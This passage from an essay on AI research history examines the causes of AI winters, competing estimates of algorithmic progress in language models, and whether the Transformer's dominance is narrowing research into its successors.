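Three waves overlapped in the late 1980s, and the lull in expert systems spans the revival of neural networks and the best years of statistical learning. With five completed waves, each dated by judgement, we couldn't tell a cycle from chance even if the intervals looked regular.

Whether a period looks like a lull also depends on what we count. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) compared 106,278 connectionist publications with 65,522 symbolic ones, found by searching a database for terms such as "perceptron" and "expert system". They measured influence by the number of works that each group of papers cites. By this measure, symbolic AI dominated from the early 1960s, and connectionist AI clearly overtook it in the mid-1990s, when the neural network revival is supposed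 to have faded.

The mismatch has two likely causes. The search also picks up papers by engineers in many other fields who used neural networks as a tool in the 1990s. And the collection runs to early 2018, so it includes the many papers published after AlexNet that cited work from the 1990s. An LSTM paper that few people noticed in 1997 therefore now counts as a sign of strength in that year.

Use of the label "AI" also changed. ARPA classed speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not class Jelinek's speech recognition work that way. The researchers who kept working on neural networks mostly called their field machine learning. Counting only work labelled AI therefore makes the 1990s look like a deep AI winter and leaves out much of the work that ended it.

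### Which causes remain in 2026

| Cause of an earlier lull | Present in 2026? |
|---|---|
| Promises far ahead of results | Partly |
| Dependence on a few funders | Yes, but now mainly companies |
| Scarce specialists and costly upkeep | Partly |
| Systems that cannot learn from data | No |
| Little commercial use | No |
| Too little data and computing power | No, as long as spending continues |

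Early AI research depended on government agencies because it had almost nothing to sell. By contrast, Senator cites estimates that corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024 and that 78 percent of organisations used AI for at least one function. The 1985 figure is about $3 billion in 2024 prices, so investment is now about 85 times larger, though the two estimates probably don't cover the same kinds of spending. AI hardware now comes from some of the world's richest companies rather than niche manufacturers.

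The current wave has some worrying similarities to earlier ones. Senator cites a 2025 finding that 95 percent of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. Pilots fail for many reasons besides the technology, as expert-system projects did, but disappointed customers helped to end the 1980s boom. Research has also become concentrated on large language models. Senator counted two papers with the term in their titles at a major AI conference in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

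The most serious remaining cause is probably dependence on a few funders. In the 1970s, Congress could hurt the leading laboratories by changing one agency's rules. Today a handful of companies pay for most of the computing power behind the largest models, and they could cut back together if profits disappointed them. Such a cutback would do more damage now than in the 1990s, when researchers could develop the LSTM on ordinary computers and wait for the games industry to produce better chips.

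## Has deep learning advanced through rare breakthroughs or steady improvement?

Some researchers credit the large gains in neural networks since AlexNet to a handful of breakthroughs, above all the Transformer, while others credit thousands of small improvements in design, training and data. Language models are the best test of these views because researchers have scored them on the same texts for more than a decade. Two of the main studies estimate the total gain from better algorithms at 22,000-fold and 3,360-fold, and they differ even more on where it came from.

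### Counting progress in compute

Researchers usually score a language model by its loss, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 10 percent gives a loss of 2.3, and 20 percent gives 1.6. No model can reach a loss of zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The lowest possible loss is called the irreducible loss.

Suppose a team's new design reaches a loss of 3 with 2 units of training compute, while the old design needs 8, so the compute-equivalent gain is 4. Reaching a loss of 2.5 takes 800 units with the old design. If the new design needs 200, the gain is still 4. If it needs only 40, the gain is 20, and the new design is a scale-dependent improvement. The team could not have predicted which would happen from the first test alone.

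### The 22,000-fold estimate

The usual starting point is the work of Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation of this form:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens of training text, and the other four terms are constants estimated from the data. Better algorithms are represented by multiplying N and D by factors that grow at a constant rate each year. A newer model therefore behaves as if it had more parameters and more training text than it really does.

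Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, or every 7.5 months in a pooled estimate. At 7.5 months, it would have halved 14.4 times from 2014 to 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. But the 90 percent range for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, and at 22 months the gain over those nine years would be only 30-fold. They also cautioned that they had never observed a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models.

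This progress looks smooth partly because the equation assumes a constant yearly rate. The team checked whether the pace had changed around each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was a little faster after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, and they had too few models to detect a modest change. They estimated that the Transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a range from 3.3 to 46. That is about a fifth of the total on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of ordinary progress. By this estimate, the Transformer was a large step in a field that was already moving quickly.

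Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the estimate may be biased because developers decide how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the estimate will understate the value of data and overstate yearly progress. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed put β, which measures the value of data, at about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. Taken at face value, that gap makes their rate of progress about nine times too high, and the halving time would be six years instead of eight months. Whitfill calls this a first pass, and the bias runs the other way if the best algorithms and the largest datasets tend to go together.

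### Taking a Transformer apart

The 3,360-fold figure comes from ablation experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older alternative, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

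| Modern component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers) before each step | Normalisation after each step | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | The original Transformer's encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GeLU units | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of adjustments | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

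These gains don't multiply. The separate results for four post-2017 changes implied a combined gain of 3.55, but when the team reversed all four at once, the measured gain was 1.33. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in a Model T. Each old component looks especially bad among newer ones it wasn't designed to work with.

At this small scale, the modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. The team could not easily test the gains from better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and a design called mixture of experts. Including published estimates for these raises the figure to about 76, but 22,000 is still nearly 300 times as large.

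### The Transformer's growing lead

The team then trained whole families of models at different sizes, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters for the Transformers and 1.6 to 20.5 million for the LSTMs. In each family, loss fell as a power of compute:

loss − 1.9 = k / C^α

The fitted loss is 1.9 + kC^(−α), where C is the training compute, 1.9 is the estimated irreducible loss and k is a constant. α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for an early-style Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes about 19 percent of the loss above 1.9 for the modern Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM.

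This small difference matters because all these curves are so flat that closing even a slight gap in loss takes an enormous amount of compute. We can use the published fits to work out how much compute an LSTM would need to match an early-style Transformer.

| Operations used by the Transformer | Operations an LSTM would need | Transformer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
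| 10²⁰ | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Only the first row is close to what the team trained, and the rest is extrapolation. If the extrapolation holds, the Transformer's lead grows about 4.5-fold with every hundredfold increase in compute, without any further inventions. The modern and early-style Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the components added after 2017 gave roughly the same gain at every scale.

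This scale dependence could explain much of the smooth exponential trend. Ho and colleagues used an equation that gave the Transformer almost the same gain at every scale, 6.6 at 10²² operations and 7.2 at 10²⁵. If its real lead widened as companies trained larger models, that would appear in their results as general progress over time. They acknowledged that their extrapolation ignored scale dependence.

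### A correction that mattered more at scale

The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. Training a Transformer takes roughly six operations per parameter per token of training text, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI measured how loss falls as parameters, data and compute increase. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives their exponents as 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute, so ten times as much compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent. Kaplan's team advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model.

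In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that model size and training text should grow in about equal proportion as compute increases. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute on a quarter of the text. With a hundred times the compute, the Chinchilla rule increases both model size and text about tenfold, while Kaplan's rule makes the model about 29 times larger and gives it 3.5 times as much text.

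By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of only 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, but 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The old rule therefore wasted little compute until training runs became huge, and exposing the mistake took a series of expensive runs. The Chinchilla rule, in turn, assumes an endless supply of fresh text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, found it suboptimal in most practical conditions once good text is scarce.

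### Adding up the gains

Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the figure they used for notable models in 2023, and reconstructed the total gain over a 2012-style LSTM.

| Change | Gain | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |
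| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The rounded factors multiply to 3,386, close to the stated total of 3,360. The shares use logarithms because gains multiply, while their logarithms add. The natural logarithm of 352 is 5.86, which is 72 percent of 8.12, the natural logarithm of 3,360. "Everything else" combines a factor of 1.33 from newer components with an estimated factor of 2 from mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks.

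The total is about a 2.1-fold gain per year since 2012. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress consists of long periods of refinement between rare changes of architecture. At 10¹⁶ operations, by contrast, they estimate that all the algorithmic progress may total only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain expected from a decade of Moore's law.

### Progress compared with what?

When an improvement's benefit depends on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with the same algorithms but 4.1 times as much compute, which is the annual growth rate for notable models. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM would grow by about 63 percent a year and be 11 times as large after five years. Its gain over an ordinary Transformer of the same size would stay at twofold, so the measured rate of progress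 would be zero.

Both figures are correct. The first measures how far the company has moved from the technology of 2012, and the second shows that its researchers have found nothing new. A forecaster who treats the 63 percent as the pace of invention will expect a steady supply of new ideas, which may not exist. The 63 percent figure would also mislead someone asking how efficiency would improve if training budgets stopped growing.

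### Doubts about the reconstruction

The biggest weakness of this estimate is the extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used about 10¹⁷ operations, and matching the 2023 Transformer requires extending the LSTM curve beyond 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25 percent in each direction, holding the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Across that range, most of the gain still came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, so that finding is much more reliable than the total.

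The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and very few studied how to scale LSTMs, so more tuning might narrow the gap. But the experiments used sequences of 128 tokens, and Transformers probably have their greatest advantage on much longer ones.

Small experiments can miss useful components too. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an addition to the Transformer called Canon layers. In models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the benefit of Canon layers was generally smaller than the random variation between runs. With 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, Transformers with Canon layers did better than those without in every matched comparison. The larger experiment also used better text, so we can't be sure that scale made the difference. But if models with 1.3 billion parameters were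 too small to detect this benefit, models with 29 million may be far too small to rule out similar benefits from other components.

Mixture of experts is a likely example. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies, one estimating its gain at a factor of 7 for 10²² operations and the other at a factor of 20 for 10²⁰. Using 7 instead of 2 in the reconstruction raises the total to about 12,000 and lowers the Transformer's share to 62 percent.

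The study also left out data and stopped at 2023. Above all, its history contains only one change of architecture. The study is fairly good evidence that gains are very unequal in size, but a single case is almost no evidence of how often such changes happen.

### The case for continuity

The Transformer, introduced in 2017, was a more gradual advance than it can appear. Researchers had added attention to recurrent networks for translation in 2014, and others had already tried self-attention, which relates the words of a text to one another. The Transformer combined these ideas with several others and removed the recurrent part. Whether it counts as a breakthrough or the last of several steps is partly a matter of judgment.

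Language models also improved on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, at roughly the same rate before and after the first Transformers. We might expect a breakthrough as large as the one Gundlach and colleagues describe to cause a jump in scores.

A breakthrough need not cause a sudden jump in progress if its value depends on scale. In 2017 few people were training language models large enough to show the Transformer's full advantage, so the gains arrived year by year as budgets grew. Many small improvements would produce a smooth curve, but so would one large improvement that companies exploited gradually. Observations of finished models may not be enough to tell these explanations apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried to measure algorithmic progress from such models, but had too few of them, across too narrow a range of compute, to test whether the gains depended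 on scale.

Contests give clearer evidence of small steps. In one, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Their 21 separate changes to nearly every part of the program cut the training time 15-fold. The contest measures time instead of operations, so the gain includes faster code as well as better learning.

Efficiency also kept improving long after the LSTM had disappeared from the leading models, so the switch from the LSTM can't explain these later gains. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It found that the compute developers in general needed to reach a given score on a difficult multiple-choice exam fell 7.5-fold over that period. Measured between the middles of the first and last groups of models, the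 improvement was about 3.5-fold a year.

The best models, however, improved mainly because of scale, to which Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier. Compute for the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the same period. Algorithms mattered far more for building small models that could match older, larger ones.

### Better data

Much of this steady gain may come from training text rather than algorithms. Beren Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), though he also saw signs that changes to architecture and training methods were starting to matter more.

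In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han compared the gains from better training text with the gains from better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10¹⁹ operations of training, the improvement in text from 2019 to 2025 gave a gain of 12.0, and the improvement in recipes gave 3.7. The 2019 text was about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest collection came from a much larger web crawl, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will help a model learn.

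Patel and Han describe the gains from newer recipes and newer text as mostly independent, because adding their effects accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, however, the gains overlap a great deal. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 44-fold improvement, but the newest recipe and newest text together gave about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. In the ablations, too, the separate gains overstated the combined one.

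These results conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues less than they seem to. Gundlach's team kept the text fixed and measured loss, so they couldn't have detected gains from better text, while Patel and Han started after the Transformer had become standard and so missed the gain from switching to it. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may help less in large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites research in which filtering eventually did more harm than good as compute grew. The benefit of better data may therefore shrink with scale, whereas the Transformer's grows.

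### Longer texts and faster code

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes guesses that better learning algorithms, excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He counts several other kinds of progress separately.

Transformers have also become better at handling long texts. A Transformer has to store information about every earlier token, so memory runs out as the text grows. A 2019 method cut the memory needed but made the models somewhat worse, and later versions recovered most of the lost quality. Byrnes thinks these changes were very important but couldn't quantify their importance. A measure based on loss over short passages would miss most of their value.

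Another category is code that makes better use of the hardware. A program called FlashAttention made some training runs three times as fast. Byrnes argues that such gains are limited, because no program can use more than 100 percent of a chip's capacity, and engineers have to repeat much of the work whenever the hardware changes.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a much higher estimate. He wrote in 2025 that leading companies regularly find improvements worth about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold and occasionally 10-fold, and guessed that these add up to about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, finds that it can use only 40 percent of its chips' capacity, down from 60, and then rewrites its code to get back to 60. Someone who counts the rewrite as a 1.5-fold gain in algorithms, and also counts all the new chips, has counted the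 same improvement twice. Amodei can see unpublished work that Byrnes cannot, but he gave no breakdown that an outsider could check.

Byrnes applied his account to nanochat, a program that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, learning algorithms for 5, faster code for 2.5 and better data for 8. These multiply to 600, but he chose them to fit, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

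### Reasoning models

Reasoning training is the best candidate for a second breakthrough. Developers give a language model problems with checkable answers, let it write long chains of intermediate steps, and adjust its parameters to make successful chains more likely. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, expressed the gain from reasoning models as an equivalent increase in training compute. They fitted a curve relating the benchmark scores of OpenAI's earlier models to their training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Other benchmarks and models gave values between 1 and 100 times, with 10 as the central estimate.

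Ho and Berg suggest that this gain may be larger than the Transformer's, at least on these benchmarks. That comparison makes sense if the Transformer's gain is 7.2, but not if it is 352 at the scale of 2023. In their comparison of two Claude models, about half of the gain came from letting the model think for longer, which made its answers 10 to 20 times as long. About a tenth of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement.

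Unlike the Transformer, reasoning training coincided with a visible acceleration in progress. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on its combined index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Reasoning training may have caused the faster gains, but companies changed much else in the same period.

Nobody has measured cleanly whether reasoning training depends on scale. Forethought thinks it probably does, because this kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and very small models rarely do. If so, researchers could have tried it years earlier and found that it didn't work.

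### Why the yearly rates differ

Anson Ho, who led the 22,000-fold study, now accepts in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that much of the measured gain may come from better data and from scaling up a few older inventions. But he thinks the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues relies on a very bold extrapolation, and he has raised his own best guess for current progress to 10-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate of 60-fold.

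| Estimate | Period | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | 2018–2026 | Learning algorithms, without the Transformer or Chinchilla | Up to 1.3 |
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | Recipes and text, in small models | 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss, as compute grows | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2014–2023 | Loss, assuming a steady rate | 3 |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | Exam scores | 3.5 |
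| Anson Ho | Recent | All training, including reasoning | 10 (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Recent | Cheapest model at each level of ability | 60 |

The estimates rise as they include more kinds of improvement. The highest also depend on how we count compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, and most estimates count only the compute used to train the small model. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress at the bottom of the table therefore comes from copying a larger model's abilities without counting the compute used to develop them.

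The difference between these sources of progress would matter most if training budgets stopped growing. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would stop widening, and a forecast based on the 2.1-fold rate would be far too high. Better data and reasoning training might still produce gains for a while. Anson Ho points out that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent inventions do.

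## Does a dominant AI method use up the ideas for its successor?

Since 2017 most people who build language models have enlarged and refined the Transformer. This may be the best use of their time, but the Transformer's successor will probably combine ideas from elsewhere, and somebody has to be working on them. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, argue that too few people are. They say a breakthrough attracts so many researchers that few continue working on other ideas, which leaves fewer ideas for the next breakthrough to draw on, and that bigger breakthroughs make this problem worse.

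On this view, a field slows down because of how its researchers divide their attention, not because they have used up the good ideas, so funders and conferences could help counter the slowdown.

### Nouns as ideas

Lu and colleagues used software to extract the nouns from the titles and abstracts of 7,180,635 English-language computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, and they treated each distinct noun as an idea. They call a noun stable in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. They count it as born the first year it is stable and dead after three years in a row without being stable. A dead noun can come back. The table follows a hypothetical noun that appears in 14 papers in year 7.

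| Year | Papers using the noun | Stable? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | No | Not yet born |
| 2 | 12 | Yes | Born |
| 3 | 15 | No, because year 4 has only 8 | Active |
| 4 | 8 | No | Active |
| 5 | 9 | No | Dead |
| 6 | 11 | Yes | Active again |

The active ideas in any year are all the nouns that have ever been stable, minus the dead ones. The team divided the data at 2012, for AlexNet, and 2017, for the Transformer. They then fitted an S-curve to the number of active ideas in each period:

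L(t) = n₀ + K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here n₀ is the starting level, r sets the speed of growth and t₀ is the midpoint. The ceiling is n₀ + K, which they call the carrying capacity, ecologists' term for the largest population a habitat can support. From some year t_d onwards, they multiply the curve by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)) to model a steady decline at rate r_d. If a field had reached a ceiling of 50,000 nouns and then declined at 2 percent a year, it would have about 47,000 active nouns three years later.

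### Results

The team also picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and measured how unevenly papers were spread across them. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all keywords are equally common and close to 1 when a few account for nearly everything. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. With only two keywords, that would be a change from a 76–24 split to 83–17. Over the same years, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40 percent to over 55 percent.

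Lu and colleagues labelled each researcher every year as working in AI, systems or theory, depending on where they published most. Of 918,862 changes of label since 1990, 53.81 percent ended in AI. The share could have reached 50 percent even if equal numbers of people had moved into and out of AI, so the figure implies only that arrivals outnumbered departures by at least 70,000 over 36 years, among 3.7 million researchers. The AI label also includes spam detection and QR codes, so researchers who moved into AI didn't necessarily work on the Transformer. Moves into AI were most likely about 32 years after a researcher's first paper, so the other fields may be losing some of their most experienced people.

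New nouns made up a larger share of stable nouns after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, but the share fell back each time. After each breakthrough, the number of active nouns climbed towards a higher ceiling and then dropped below it, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the Transformer. In the period of large language models, the curve began to bend down before reaching the new ceiling, though the team considers this period too short for a definite claim.

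AI had more new nouns than the rest of computer science, and fewer of its nouns fell out of use. Its lead in new nouns widened with each breakthrough. If breakthroughs use up ideas, they seem to do so mainly in the fields neighbouring AI. That could still matter, since breakthroughs sometimes depend on ideas from neighbouring fields.

### What the nouns miss

"Attention" was an ordinary word in computer science long before researchers built it into neural networks, so its new meaning would not count as a birth, while a new product name would. The newsletter Popular AI made a similar objection in an early response, *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026): researchers can develop new methods using familiar words, and a fashionable term can spread without any discovery. Lu and colleagues found the same pattern with different software and with phrases instead of single nouns, so the pattern in the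 text is probably real, but we still don't know whether it tracks ideas.

The threshold of ten papers also favours large fields. A noun that occurs in one abstract in 20,000 appears in 5 papers if the field publishes 100,000 a year and in 20 if it publishes 400,000. Some of the rise in carrying capacity may therefore reflect an increase in the number of papers.

The results for the latest years are the least reliable. A noun counts as stable in 2025 only if it appears often enough in 2026, but the team's data end in December 2025. The test for 2024 depends on papers from 2025, and the catalogue probably hadn't added all of them yet. If a fifth were missing, a noun that normally appears in 12 papers a year would appear in fewer than 10 and fail the test. This would reduce births immediately and could cause nouns that had already missed a year or two to count as dead. The team reports this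 kind of downturn under large language models.

Researchers also now write with the help of language models. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.5 million full papers and found that the use of 796 words surged after 2022 and the use of 199 declined, with the largest changes in computer science. Most of these words are common enough to stay above a threshold of ten papers, so the effect on word births and deaths is probably small.

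### Fitting the cycles

The curve has six adjustable parameters, and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only six yearly counts. A curve that flexible can pass very close to all six points whether or not there is a cycle, so the fit for AlexNet is almost no evidence of one. The ceilings are also hard to estimate, as with any S-curve. A drop below a ceiling that the field never reached may just mean the estimate was too high.

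The team chose the dividing dates in advance. A stronger test would estimate the dates from the data, or repeat the analysis with arbitrary dates such as 2008 and 2014 to see whether similar cycles appear. The published method also has only one period after 2017, so it is unclear how the curve distinguishes a decline after the Transformer from one after large language models.

The larger problem is that the data include no case of a successor arriving late. The Transformer came five years after AlexNet, when research attention was still spread as evenly as in the 1990s. Large language models surged about five years later, but they are Transformers. Nothing has replaced the Transformer yet, so we can't tell whether the narrowing of research since 2017 has made it harder to replace.

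### Structural biology after AlphaFold

Lu and colleagues looked for the same cycle in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The field's two recent breakthroughs were cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules with a beam of electrons, and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence.

In papers from 2010 to 2025, the share of new nouns rose and fell twice. The first peak came before the journal *Nature Methods* named cryo-electron microscopy its method of the year in late 2015. The second, smaller rise began in late 2018, when AlphaFold first entered a prediction contest. Most biologists couldn't use AlphaFold's predictions until July 2021, so the timing of the second rise fits AlphaFold only loosely.

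The number of active nouns grew more slowly and then fell after cryo-electron microscopy. It grew again after AlphaFold, and more strongly than the number of new nouns. Lu and colleagues suggest that AlphaFold revived nearly abandoned questions by solving protein structures that experimenters had long failed to determine. This renewed growth fits poorly with the claim that each breakthrough exhausts a field more than the last.

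Other researchers have found little sign that ideas are running out. Hill and Stein, in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (2026), found that the rate at which biologists determine structures by experiment has barely changed since AlphaFold's predictions became available. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* covers 248,191 papers that draw on knowledge of protein structures and finds that little-studied human genes and genes without experimental structures have received more attention since 2021. But these results concern which proteins biologists study, not whether anyone is working on a better method than AlphaFold.

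### Has work on alternatives shrunk?

Several studies agree that AI research stopped broadening, but they disagree on when. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (*A narrowing of AI research?*, 2020) sorted AI preprints by topic and measured how evenly they were spread and how different the topics were. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. Bekkerman and colleagues found that computer-science papers were already growing more alike in 2015, when their data begin, which was before the Transformer existed. They found that this trend has slowed slightly since 2021.

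Bekkerman and colleagues also show how easily such measures mislead. Much of the apparent rapid convergence among papers in medicine and biology disappeared when they removed 105 standard phrases about things like licensing and authors' roles.

These studies mostly measure shares, so a decline needn't mean fewer papers, as with the physics topics. AI's rise from 40 to 55 percent of computer science cut the share of everything else from 60 to 45 percent. The number of other papers would still have grown if the total rose by more than a third over the eight years, or about 3.7 percent a year.

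Paper counts from leading conferences show this happening within AI. For *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) collected the papers accepted at five of these conferences.

| Papers at five conferences | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "language model" among the keywords | Under 340 | 3,720 | Over 10-fold |
| All others | Over 8,390 | 16,080 | About 1.9-fold |
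| Total | 8,733 | 19,800 | 2.3-fold |

Papers on other topics nearly doubled in three years. Work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, grew from about 128 papers to 2,101. But counting all papers on other topics overstates the amount of work on alternatives to Transformers, because many of those papers use Transformers for images or other data.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, found that publication rates for older rivals to neural networks, such as decision trees and support vector machines, stayed roughly flat after 2013 while work on deep learning grew rapidly. A steady publication rate may be enough to keep an idea available for someone to combine with others, but it is less likely to let a rival catch up, because chip designers and programmers keep improving the tools that suit the leading method.

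Published papers also leave out much of what companies do. Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers, but companies can keep results private. OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its main models after 2020. A laboratory could be working on several possible successors to the Transformer without mentioning any of them in a published abstract.

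### The case for concentration

Koch and Peterson trace AI's narrowness to benchmarking, which they also credit with much of its progress. In 1985 Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA, proposed making speech-recognition teams compete on recordings they had never heard. The winner would get the grant, but every team had to share its methods. Researchers had argued for years without settling whether statistical or rule-based methods were better. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical program narrowly beat a rule-based one. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won decisively.

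Contests like this spread through AI. For about 25 years they supported a variety of methods, because several did about equally well on small datasets. After AlexNet, neural networks benefited far more than rival methods from large datasets and graphics chips, and the safest way to publish a record score was to slightly improve the method that held the record. Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture, but they think the field advanced fastest largely because outsiders set it narrow, measurable goals.

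Benchmarks let researchers quickly see that statistical speech recognition and AlexNet worked better than existing methods, but they also lead researchers to abandon new methods that start off behind. A future design whose lead grows with training compute, as the Transformer's seems to, might show no advantage in any experiment a university could afford.

A simple example shows when concentration becomes costly. Suppose a model's score depends on both its design and its training method:

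| | Current training method | New training method |
|---|---|---|
| Current design | 5 | 4 |
| New design | 3 | 9 |

Researchers who start with the current combination and change one thing at a time always get a worse score and go back, so if everyone starts there, nobody finds the combination that scores 9. Someone already working on the new design, which scores only 3, is one change away from it. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, simulated searches with many such interacting choices. When the simulated researchers copied their most successful neighbour more often, they improved faster at first but explored less in the long run.

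Concentrating on one method is therefore sensible while it keeps producing results, provided enough people are working on something else when it stops. François Chollet, an AI researcher, told Koch and Peterson that he expected the field to develop new directions once progress with the current approach stalled. Klinger and colleagues are less confident that alternatives will survive until then. A laboratory that keeps working on an alternative pays the full cost, while its competitors share the benefit, so each has reason to leave the work to others.

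Lu and colleagues worry that reviewers make this worse. Several conferences now ask authors who submit more papers to review more. In the team's simulation of 100 researchers, five of them very prolific, this policy made the accepted papers cluster around the prolific authors' tastes. But the simulated reviewers gave their own taste 7.5 times as much weight as a paper's quality, which nearly guaranteed that result. The team presents the simulation as an illustration rather than a prediction.

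### What would show a delay?

To test whether narrow fields produce fewer breakthroughs than broad ones, we would need to compare many fields, defining breakthroughs in advance and accounting for research effort. Suppose broad fields average one breakthrough a decade and narrow fields average half that. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, we would have to follow about 23 fields of each kind for 20 years and would expect to see around 70 breakthroughs, more than AI alone can supply.

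Even then, narrow fields might have fewer breakthroughs because the alternatives had already failed, which would also explain why the fields narrowed. In that case, protecting the alternatives would achieve little. A funder could test this by supporting unfashionable methods in randomly chosen fields and comparing the results with similar fields that got no such support.

In AI, a fall in the number of people and the amount of compute working on alternatives would be a better warning sign than a fall in their share of the total. The clearest evidence that a dominant method had delayed its successor would be a successor whose ingredients had been ready for years while nobody had the staff or compute to try them. AlexNet doesn't qualify, because the data and chips its main idea needed weren't available earlier. Chirped pulse amplification comes closer, but the missing idea came from radar,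 so more variety within laser research might not have helped.

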